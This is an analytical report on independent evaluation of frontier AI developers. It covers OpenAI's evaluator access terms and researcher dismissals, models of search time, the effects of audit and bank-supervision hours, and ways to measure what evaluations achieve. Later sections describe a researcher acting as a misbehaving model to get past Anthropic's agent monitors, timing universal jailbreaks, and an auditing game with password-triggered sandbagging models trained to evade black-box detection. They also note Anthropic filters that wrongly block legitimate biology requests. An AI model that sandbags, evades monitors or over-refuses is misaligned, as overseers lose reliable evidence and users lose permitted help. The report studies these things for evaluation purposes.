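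The security concern is reasonable. A company's chat system contains personal messages, legal advice and probably most of its trade secrets, and six outsiders able to search it could find a lot of this material. But that was a reason for OpenAI to promise less in September, and scoped access still falls short of employee-like access. The lack of standards doesn't explain the shortfall either, since Anthropic was able to give METR roughly the access of its risk teams a month after promising it.

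OpenAI has a better case when judged against the Accord. It said the agreements support its commitments under the Accord and, as thezvi points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. Four outside organisations, two of them on assignments of six weeks or more, plausibly satisfy a clause that calls for one auditor or evaluator. The main gap is that the clause concerns whether the company's controls work as intended, and the most directly relevant study, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still pending when OpenAI announced the programme.

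In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's work could prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models act against users, or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding. The article may only be describing the terms Apollo published in November, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has tightened them since.

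### The dismissals

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three worked on safety or alignment, and that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni similarly says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to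 outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the full statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. They gave no details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

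Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The two accounts could overlap if the researchers shared something with METR that they thought was part of the job and OpenAI thought was confidential. OpenAI could probably settle the matter by publishing evidence, but that might expose the information it says it was protecting, and employers have ordinary legal reasons to stay quiet.

The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to him or to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If he is right about the mood, Apollo could get every interview it asks for and learn little, yet the time would still count in full as person-days. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what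 they may discuss with assessors.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with third-party researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed and was finalising contracts with assessors. It signed them within six weeks, so Balesni's fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR hasn't come true. However, METR's first assignment is smaller than the one it proposed.

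### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

In September, more than 100 AI researchers asked in a public letter on embedded evaluation for evaluators with no other significant business with frontier AI companies. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, comes closest to meeting this condition, while Faculty fits poorly because its parent company has dealings with Anthropic. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which makes it an awkward choice of assessor.

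Evaluators without commercial ties still need a way to pay their staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. An evaluator that refuses company money depends on donors, and keeping six people inside one developer for years is expensive for a nonprofit. Requiring evaluators to have no commercial ties could therefore make them more independent but reduce the person-days they work, at least until governments or a pooled fund pay for the work.

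It also wouldn't change who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own, and OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators different terms. A law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposes, could give the choice to someone else.

### Can six people cover a whole company?

Six people is a very small team to evaluate a frontier developer. If Larkfield has 1,000 technical staff, they work 84,000 person-days in four months, while a team the size of Apollo's works 504, or 0.6% as many. Apollo has four large questions to answer, so it can spend an average of 126 person-days on each.

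Three researchers spent up to 18 person-days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident, and still had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was too much material to read. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and that the state's attorney general said the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. At 18 person-days each, investigating all 80 would take 1,440 person-days, almost three times Apollo's ceiling. Most of them were probably smaller, so the real figure would be lower, but six people would still have to choose which ones to investigate.

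Auditors and inspectors normally check a sample of what a company has done and draw conclusions about the rest. Even a small sample can be informative. If 100 of Larkfield's 1,000 technical staff know about a hidden problem, and the evaluators interview 30 people picked at random, the chance of reaching at least one who knows is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. At half a day each, the 30 interviews take 15 person-days.

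This works only if the evaluators pick the sample and the people they pick are willing to talk. If Larkfield draws up the list and leaves out the 100, the evaluators have no chance of interviewing one of them, and doubling the number of interviews won't help. A company acting in good faith might do better than chance by choosing its best-informed people, but the evaluators couldn't tell whether it had. So the size of Apollo's team is probably a smaller problem than the approved list of employees and the agreed set of models. METR's team at Anthropic also has only six people, but it has access like that of the internal risk teams, so it can apparently follow a lead from one system to another without negotiating a new scope.

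## Does more time lead to better oversight?

Six evaluators will almost certainly find more flaws in four months than in three days. How many more depends on how hard the flaws are to find and on whether the evaluators spend the extra time searching.

### A simple model of the search

Suppose that flaws of one kind take an expert 10 working days to find on average, and that she is as likely to find a given flaw on one day of searching as on any other. Her chance of finding it within *t* days is then

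1 − e^(−t/10)

The term e^(−t/10), where e is about 2.718, is the chance that she has not found the flaw after *t* days. The formula gives nearly the same result as a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw each day. With that daily chance, she would miss it three days in a row with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, and find it 27% of the time, compared with 26% from the formula. For harder flaws that take 60 days to find on average, the 10 becomes 60.

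The table shows her chances of finding each kind of flaw if she searches every day and if she loses two days to set-up.

| Expert-days | 10-day flaw | 10-day flaw, two days lost | 60-day flaw | 60-day flaw, two days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 7 | 50% | 39% | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 86% | 83% | 28% | 26% |
| 60 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 62% |

Missing accounts and broken software reduce her chance of finding a flaw most when she has little time. Losing two days cuts her chance of finding the easier flaw from 26% to 10% if she has three days, but by only three percentage points if she has 20. Even with 20 full days, she is more likely to miss the harder flaw than to find it. She would need about 138 days for a 90% chance of finding it, compared with 23 days for the easier flaw.

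By this estimate, Apollo's four months at OpenAI could meaningfully improve oversight. Its team has at most 126 person-days for each of its four questions, which would give it an 88% chance of finding a flaw that takes an average of 60 person-days to find. If delays and other duties cut the time to 66 person-days, the chance would fall to 67%.

Returns also diminish faster for the 10-day flaw than for the 60-day flaw. The first day of searching adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of finding the 10-day flaw, and the twentieth adds only 1.4. For the 60-day flaw, the first day adds 1.7 points and the twentieth still adds 1.2. A team that has stopped finding new flaws may therefore have found most of the easy ones while still missing most of the hard ones.

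The model also gives the chance that a flaw exists when evaluators have searched and found nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a new AI model has a particular 10-day flaw. If an expert searches for three days and doesn't find it, the chance falls only to 43%. After 20 days, it falls to 12%. For a 60-day flaw, 20 days of unsuccessful searching lowers the chance only from 50% to 42%, which gives little reason to launch with more confidence.

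All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows in advance whether a flaw will take 10 days or 60. The model also assumes that every day of searching is equally productive. Real evaluators get better as they learn how an AI model behaves, which would explain why one GPT-4 tester said some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. But a team that relies on ready-made tests may need only two days to find everything those tests can reveal, and then run out of ideas.

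The assumption that people are interchangeable is even less realistic. In the formula, 20 experts working for one day do as well as one expert working for 20 days. But if each expert needs two days to set up, the 20 experts find nothing. Some work also has to happen in order, because nobody can read a test's transcripts before someone has built the test.

Finally, the model assumes that the expert could find the flaw eventually. If she has only a customer's access and the flaw is a hidden trigger, her average search time might be thousands of days, and a longer window would barely raise her chance of finding it.

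### What larger token budgets revealed

Charnock and colleagues expect longer windows to reveal more hidden capabilities if staffing stays the same. This is plausible, but they argue for it rather than measure it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* comes closer to a measurement, although it varies the compute AI agents use, not the time evaluators spend. The institute gave agents a token budget, which limits how many tokens (small chunks of text, often parts of words) they can process during a task. It then raised the budget and recorded how scores changed on tests of hacking, software engineering, academic questions and healthcare.

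About 8% of the institute's hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

The budget made an even bigger difference to the models' time horizons on hacking tasks. AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The most capable models' horizon rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

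A difference that large could change a release decision. If Larkfield had promised extra safeguards for any model that could do eight hours of expert hacking, it could have released this model without them based on the cheaper test, but not based on the more expensive one.

The AI Security Institute's early testing scheme left open whether a quick automated round might miss dangers that a deeper one would find. The token results suggest that it can, at least for hacking. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

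Short testing windows make large token budgets harder to use. If an agent processes 500 tokens a second, including text it rereads, an attempt with 2.5 million tokens takes about 83 minutes and one with 50 million takes nearly 28 hours. An evaluator with three days has time for two of the longer attempts in sequence, or only one more if a bug ruins the first. She can run many tasks in parallel if the developer allows enough traffic, but Apollo had high-throughput access to Astra for only two of its three days.

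This problem will probably get worse as models improve. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it. It compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and estimated that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A testing period long enough to test a model on one-hour tasks may therefore be too short for a successor that can do a week's work.

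However, money can make up for some of the missing time, because a well-funded team can run more tests at once. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, which would especially help evaluators who have only a few days.

Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks agents gain most where they can check their own work, for example by running code. Its results also cover only what models can do, not whether they would deceive their users.

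### Longer audits and flattering accounts

Financial auditors have recorded their hours for decades, and researchers have compared those hours with the accounts the auditors approved. Many of these researchers look for earnings management, which is adjusting the accounts to make profits look better. Accruals, such as a sale recorded this year that the customer will pay for next year, often depend on estimates that managers can skew. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and treat the unexplained part, known as abnormal or discretionary accruals, as a sign of earnings management.

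*Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) covers the hours worked on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more likely to increase profit than reduce it, and the increases were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up to zero or just above, which let them avoid reporting a small loss. In Italy, longer audits were similarly linked to lower abnormal accruals, according to *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours*.

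Auditors don't assign their hours at random. Cho, Ki and Kwon (2017) found that they spend more time on companies whose accruals are a poor guide to cash flow. This should make long audits look worse than they are, because the companies that get them have worse accounts to begin with. Caramanis and Lennox still found that long audits went with better accounts, and the result held after they allowed for the influence of earnings management on hours.

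But the bias could also make longer audits look more effective than they are. A manager who plans to inflate profits may press for a short audit, while an honest one may answer every question and pay for a longer audit. Short audits and inflated profits would then go together even if an extra week of auditing changed nothing. Abnormal accruals are also an imperfect measure of inflated profits, since a fast-growing company can have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons.

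### When South Korea set standard hours

South Korea's government tried to improve audits by making them longer. It changed the law after a series of accounting scandals, including a fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. In February 2019, the country's institute of accountants published standard audit hours, which depend on a company's size, whether it is listed on a stock market, how complex its business is and who audits it.

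Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, compared listed companies' accounts for 2018, before the audit-hour standard applied, with those for 2019. The sample contained 3,928 sets of annual accounts. Discretionary accruals, in either direction, averaged 7.7% of a company's assets. After adjusting for size, debt, profitability and several other factors, they found that the figure was 1.1 percentage points lower in 2019, a fall of about 14% relative to the average.

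This is weak evidence that the hours caused the improvement. The study has no comparison group of companies unaffected by the reform, so other changes in 2019 could explain the result. For example, auditors of the largest listed companies also had to start auditing internal accounting controls that they had previously only reviewed.

Kim and Jeong then tested whether companies with bigger increases in hours improved more. They kept only the 952 companies whose accruals had moved in the right direction and dropped the 984, slightly more than half, whose accruals had got worse. Among the 952, a 10% increase in hours went with an extra improvement of 0.45 percentage points. Dropping the others makes the test unreliable, because longer hours would appear to help even if they merely went with bigger changes in both directions.

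The same 952 companies improved more for each extra hour when auditors spent a larger share of their time on quarterly and half-yearly reviews. *Does continuous auditing enhance the quality of financial reporting?* (Lee, Kang and colleagues) also found that companies audited for more hours in the first three quarters had lower discretionary accruals. AI evaluators might do better to spread their hours over a model's development than to save them for the last week, although evidence from a different field can only hint at this.

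South Korea offers better evidence of what happens when somebody publishes a target. Between 2011 and 2014, its accountants' institute issued average audit hours for each industry and company size, as guidance without penalties. Kim and Jeong describe a 2017 study by Shin and Jeong, which found that auditors moved their hours closer to those averages each year. Auditors who worked more than the average cut their hours every year, so the published figure acted partly as a ceiling.

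Shin and Jeong also found diminishing returns. More hours were associated with significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies whose audit hours were below the published average, but made no significant difference at companies above it. This is what one would expect if auditors had already done the most useful checks by the time they reached the average. It doesn't prove that the hours above the average were wasted, because auditors choose where to spend their time.

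There is also some evidence that auditors padded their hours. The Korean Accounting Association looked at audit adjustments, which are corrections to a company's accounts during an audit and so resemble a count of flaws found. Longer audits were more likely to produce them, but the link weakened after the standard hours took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. Auditors may have been filling time to reach the standard, or companies may have started preparing better accounts, which would leave less to correct.

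The extra hours were expensive. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that audit fees rose by 84.1% over four years and that the improvement in quality was judged minimal. The companies that pay these fees argue that nobody has shown a clear link between the standard hours and better audits.

The suggested 20 business days for AI evaluations could have similar effects. Evaluators who now get three days would benefit if developers treated 20 as a minimum. But a team that needed 40 days might find it harder to get that long once 20 became normal, and a team that finished in 12 might spend the other eight rerunning old tests.

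### What happens when bank examiners spend more time

Bank supervision offers better evidence about cause and effect. Federal Reserve examiners read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and order them to fix problems. They spend far more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more examination time with those that get less is misleading.

Suppose examiners spend 100 hours at a safe bank and 300 at a risky one. The safe bank has a 1% chance of getting into trouble. The risky bank has a 12% chance, which would have been 15% if examiners had given it only 100 hours. Comparing the two banks would suggest that 200 extra hours raise the chance of trouble by 11 percentage points, when they lowered the risky bank's chance by three.

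Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose borders have hardly changed since 1913. Each district's staff pay most attention to the largest banks in their area, and a bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank eleventh in another. Using examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014, the researchers found that the top banks in a district got at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

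They then matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. This gave them 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks between 1991 and 2014. The top banks' profits were steadier, with a standard deviation 40% lower than their matches'. Their share of troubled loans was about 25% lower, although that result was less certain. The benefits were greatest in downturns. The top banks were no less profitable than their matches and grew no more slowly.

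The researchers estimate that 20% more hours of supervision go with 9–10% less volatility in a bank's earnings. But the biggest bank in a region may have other advantages, such as loyal customers, that the matching might not fully account for. The researchers also had no measure of how good the supervision was, and for the years before 2006 they had to use a bank's rank as a stand-in for hours.

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, also used Federal Reserve work hours and looked for changes in them that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. One came from the examination calendar, because supervisors examine some smaller, healthy banks only every second year. Another arose because a bank tends to get less attention when other banks in its district need more. The third was the extra attention that Hirtle and colleagues had found.

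Each method gave similar results. Doubling the hours at a bank reduced its chance of failing or receiving a failing grade from supervisors the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the reduction was 8 points. A regional slump could distort the neighbour method's results by both distracting the examiners and hurting the bank directly, but the examination calendar shouldn't have this problem.

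The researchers also found that moving hours to some banks can raise risk at others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted attention from small banks to large ones. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across all banks went up. The regulators may still have been right, because the failure of a large bank does more damage. AI evaluators also have to choose where to send their staff. If METR needs six people at Anthropic all year, it has fewer people to send to other developers, so a rise in hours at one company may mean fewer hours at another.

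*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses a natural experiment from the 1980s, when the regional office that supervised some American savings banks, or thrifts, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. All but 11 of the office's employees quit rather than relocate, and only two of those who stayed were field agents, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on the study. In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 people from other districts for six weeks to catch up.

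While the examiners were gone, the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an earlier version of the paper that the extra risk-taking stopped once the outside examiners arrived.

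The staff left because of the move, not because of anything the thrifts had done, which makes this unusually good evidence of cause and effect. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a discussion of the study, Manela (2018) says a bad economy is a general difficulty for such research because it can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. A slump confined to the affected states could explain part of the difference, but it would be a strange coincidence if it had ended just as the examiners came back.

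These bank studies largely answer the objection that hours look useful or useless only because supervisors spend more of them on riskier banks. They also suggest that diminishing returns depend on where the hours go, since the riskiest banks gained the most from extra supervision.

### Hours from different people

An hour of one person's time can still achieve more than an hour of another's. In the search model, an expert who needs 10 days on average to find a flaw has a 39% chance of finding it within five days. A less skilled colleague who needs 40 days on average takes 20 days to reach the same chance.

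Examiners differ in their willingness to act as well as in their skill. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) reports that some American banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and that the state examiners are more lenient. A bank could therefore get the same number of examiner hours two years in a row but much stricter supervision in one of them. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that stricter supervision closes failing banks sooner and reduces the cost of dealing with them, but also makes credit harder to get.

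Job titles may not be a reliable way to adjust for skill. Kim and Jeong expected extra audit hours to help more when senior auditors did a larger share of the work, but found no significant difference. They suspect that short-staffed firms had moved senior people with little recent auditing experience over from other work. Their selective sample limits this finding too, but AI evaluators are also expanding quickly and could easily have the same problem.

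Differences in skill are a strong reason not to rank two evaluators by their hours, but a much weaker reason to ignore a change in one team's hours. If OpenAI gives the same Apollo researchers 20 days instead of three, with the same access, they will be about as skilled as before and have more time to look for problems.

### Why AI evaluators may get less from each hour

Bank examiners have powers that most AI evaluators lack. They can demand a plan with a timetable for fixing a problem, and a bank that ignores them may face fines or limits on its growth. The hours they spend are presumably useful partly because of these powers. An AI evaluator who finds a flaw on her twentieth day may only be able to report it and hope the developer delays the launch.

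Examiners also change what banks do before anything has gone wrong. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that examiners' attention may give a bank's risk managers more influence over colleagues chasing short-term profit, though the data can't confirm it. The thrifts in Kandrac and Schlusche's study took more risks when examiners rarely came. METR's staff could have a similar influence at Anthropic, because they are there while employees are still deciding how to train and test a model. An evaluator who arrives three days before a launch can look for flaws in the finished model, but most of the decisions that produced them have already been made.

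## What shows that an evaluation achieved something?

One way to judge an evaluation by its results is to measure the share of a company's safety claims that someone independent has checked. EvalEval, a project that collects test results for AI models, already separates the scores developers report for their own models from those reported by third parties. It calls an area with only developers' scores "a visible blind spot".

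The share of claims reviewed depends on how finely someone divides them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three threats in the report: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts four, apparently because it splits the weapons threat in two. METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, which is two-thirds of the threats by the first count and half by the second.

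### Flaws, repairs and decisions

Evaluators can also count the flaws they find and weight them by severity. Suppose a minor flaw gets 1 point and a critical one gets 20. A team that finds 12 minor flaws scores 12, and a team that finds one critical flaw scores 20. If a critical flaw got 10 points instead, the first team would score higher, even though neither team's work had changed.

Severity can also depend on who might exploit the flaw. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher acted as a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current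 models would find it very hard to do the same. These vulnerabilities would deserve a high severity score if the concern is a human insider, but a lower one if it is today's models.

The share of flaws fixed is the number of repairs divided by the number of confirmed flaws. Time to fix should run from the day the evaluator reports a flaw to the day she retests it and finds it gone. Suppose Larkfield fixes six easy flaws in two days each and still has four hard ones open after 90 days. Even counting the open flaws, its median time to fix is two days, but the average is at least 37 days, so publishing only the median would make the company look very quick.

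Both figures leave out the time before anyone noticed the flaw. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter), and it then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a company closed such a gap the day after discovering it, its time to fix would be one day, although the filter had been deficient for most of a year.

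Counting the decisions an evaluation changed requires comparing what a company planned before the results came in with what it did afterwards. Dario Amodei gives an example in a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost a good part of its lead by waiting.

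A four-month delay is a substantial outcome if safety tests caused it. However, Amodei was defending his company's record, and he does not give the original release date or identify the tests that changed it. Counting changed decisions can also reward mistakes, since a delay over a false alarm would count. It can also be unfair to evaluators who work with a cautious company, because that company may have planned to wait whatever they found.

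### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are unusually useful for these measures because some of them cover a company's text both before and after changes. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic therefore revised its case within three weeks, plausibly because of METR's comments. METR expected the public report to change to resemble the later version, and it listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

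METR's next review, published on 8 May, was harsher. It covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how Opus 4.6 was used inside the company.

METR did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully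 automating it.

A plain count of flaws would give the miscounted response the same weight as that gap in the argument. Counting the claims checked also works poorly for this review, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A useful record would therefore have separate entries for whether the claim is probably true ("yes" for this section) and whether the company's evidence supports it ("no").

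METR recommended a bigger sample, finer answer options, a different framing and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic prepared changes to the section, and METR reviewed those too. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. Someone counting revisions would record a success here, even though the changes did not resolve METR's concern.

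*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further progress. METR published its reviews of the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November. thezvi writes that METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. If this refers to the October review, as it probably does, METR had again agreed with a conclusion while doubting how Anthropic reached it.

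By November METR also had much better evidence on automated research. Anthropic has set itself a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and invited METR to investigate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026), which is at most 220 person-days.

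METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. One of the main pieces of evidence was a set of benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR again used employees' self-reports, including informal polls in which users of the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times the normal level. This time it also had test scores and interviews, so it did not have to rely on the polls.

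Access to unreleased models made a measurable difference. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company's threshold "has already been crossed". METR's findings make the August claim much harder to rely on, but they don't quite refute it, because the estimate is for October, its range extends well below two, and rapid progress on benchmarks may not mean equally rapid progress in research.

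It is less clear whether the 220 person-days changed anything at Anthropic. The company had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reached the threshold, so a finding that it has reached it should affect what it does. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His agreement doesn't show that the company has acted on the findings. Outsiders can't weigh the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic told readers the report "is missing too much".

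### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

METR was judging arguments, but evaluators who test a safeguard can get a number more directly by timing how long skilled people need to break it. AISI does this with universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. It counts the expert hours from the start of the attempt to the first jailbreak that works.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but some took much longer to find than others. The time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

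The 40-fold figure compares two models on one kind of request, and AISI claimed an increase only for certain models and certain kinds of request. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise from minutes to several hours more broadly, as an improvement "between model generations", though it adds that protection varies between companies.

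A long time can also mean that the attackers were unskilled or unlucky. If Larkfield hires beginners to attack its new safeguard, it will probably record a longer time than AISI would. It could guard against this by having the same people attack an older safeguard whose strength is already known. Several independent attempts would also help, since one lucky guess can cut the time from a week to an afternoon. If two people work for three days, or 48 hours in total, without succeeding, the result is "more than 48 hours", and the safeguard might still fail on the fourth day.

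Finding a jailbreak can take much longer than using one, because once somebody has shared a working method, the next person may need only a few minutes to copy it. A developer can also make a safeguard harder to beat by blocking more requests of every kind. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei admits that Anthropic's biological filters wrongly block so much that biologists joke about them. The hours needed to defeat a safeguard are therefore more informative when reported with the share of legitimate requests it refuses.

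### Finding flaws planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many ordinary flaws a model has, but planting known flaws makes it possible to measure the share that an evaluation finds. One team alters some copies of a model, and another looks for the alterations without knowing where they are. The detection rate is the number found divided by the number planted. The searchers also need some unaltered copies, or copies with harmless oddities, so that the organisers can count false alarms.

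*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do during a test. AISI ran it with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three, which were benign, distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to decide which models were sandbagging.

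In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours, about what four people work in a week. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, a detection rate of 50%, but they missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so they classified one model out of five correctly.

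In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours with the same models and was allowed to train them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden ability in every sandbagger, and the team identified the one they had missed. But some benign models also improved, which looked suspicious, and the team still classified only two of the five benign models correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger without running any tests would also have produced a 100% detection rate. A company that publishes its detection rate without its false alarms can therefore hide how often it misclassifies benign models.

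The second phase had half the hours of the first and a slightly better result, so the new form of access probably helped more than the extra time. But the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models by then, so the comparison isn't clean. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one blue team and ten models (five of them from an easier practice round) are too few to estimate detection rates. The flaws may also have been unusually hard to find, since people had designed them to fool the searchers.

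Detection rates also depend on the kind of flaw and the tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator tried different sets of auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and black-box tools were the most successful. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, however, the red team beat black-box methods by training its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker one. An evaluator who does well on one set of planted flaws could therefore do badly on another.

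### What a clean result means

A clean result should be more reassuring when the search was better at finding flaws. The search model used invented detection rates, but a planted-flaw test can measure one.

Suppose Larkfield commissions a long evaluation of one new model and a short evaluation of another. It also gives each evaluation team 20 test copies, 10 with a planted flaw and 10 without, and doesn't tell them which are which.

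| | Long evaluation | Short evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on task | 600 | 80 |
| Flaws found in the new model | 0 | 5 |
| Planted flaws found | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| False alarms on clean copies | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The long evaluation took more hours and caught more planted flaws, but the short one produced more findings. If Larkfield divides the planted flaws caught by the time spent, the short evaluation ranks higher, with 3.75 per 100 hours against 1.5.

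To work out how reassuring a clean result is, let *p* be the chance beforehand that the model has a certain kind of flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The chance that the flaw is there after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If *p* is 30%, a clean result from the long evaluation lowers the chance of a flaw to about 5%, while one from the short evaluation would lower it only to 27%. The first team therefore achieved something by finding nothing in 600 hours, even though it would score zero on any count of flaws.

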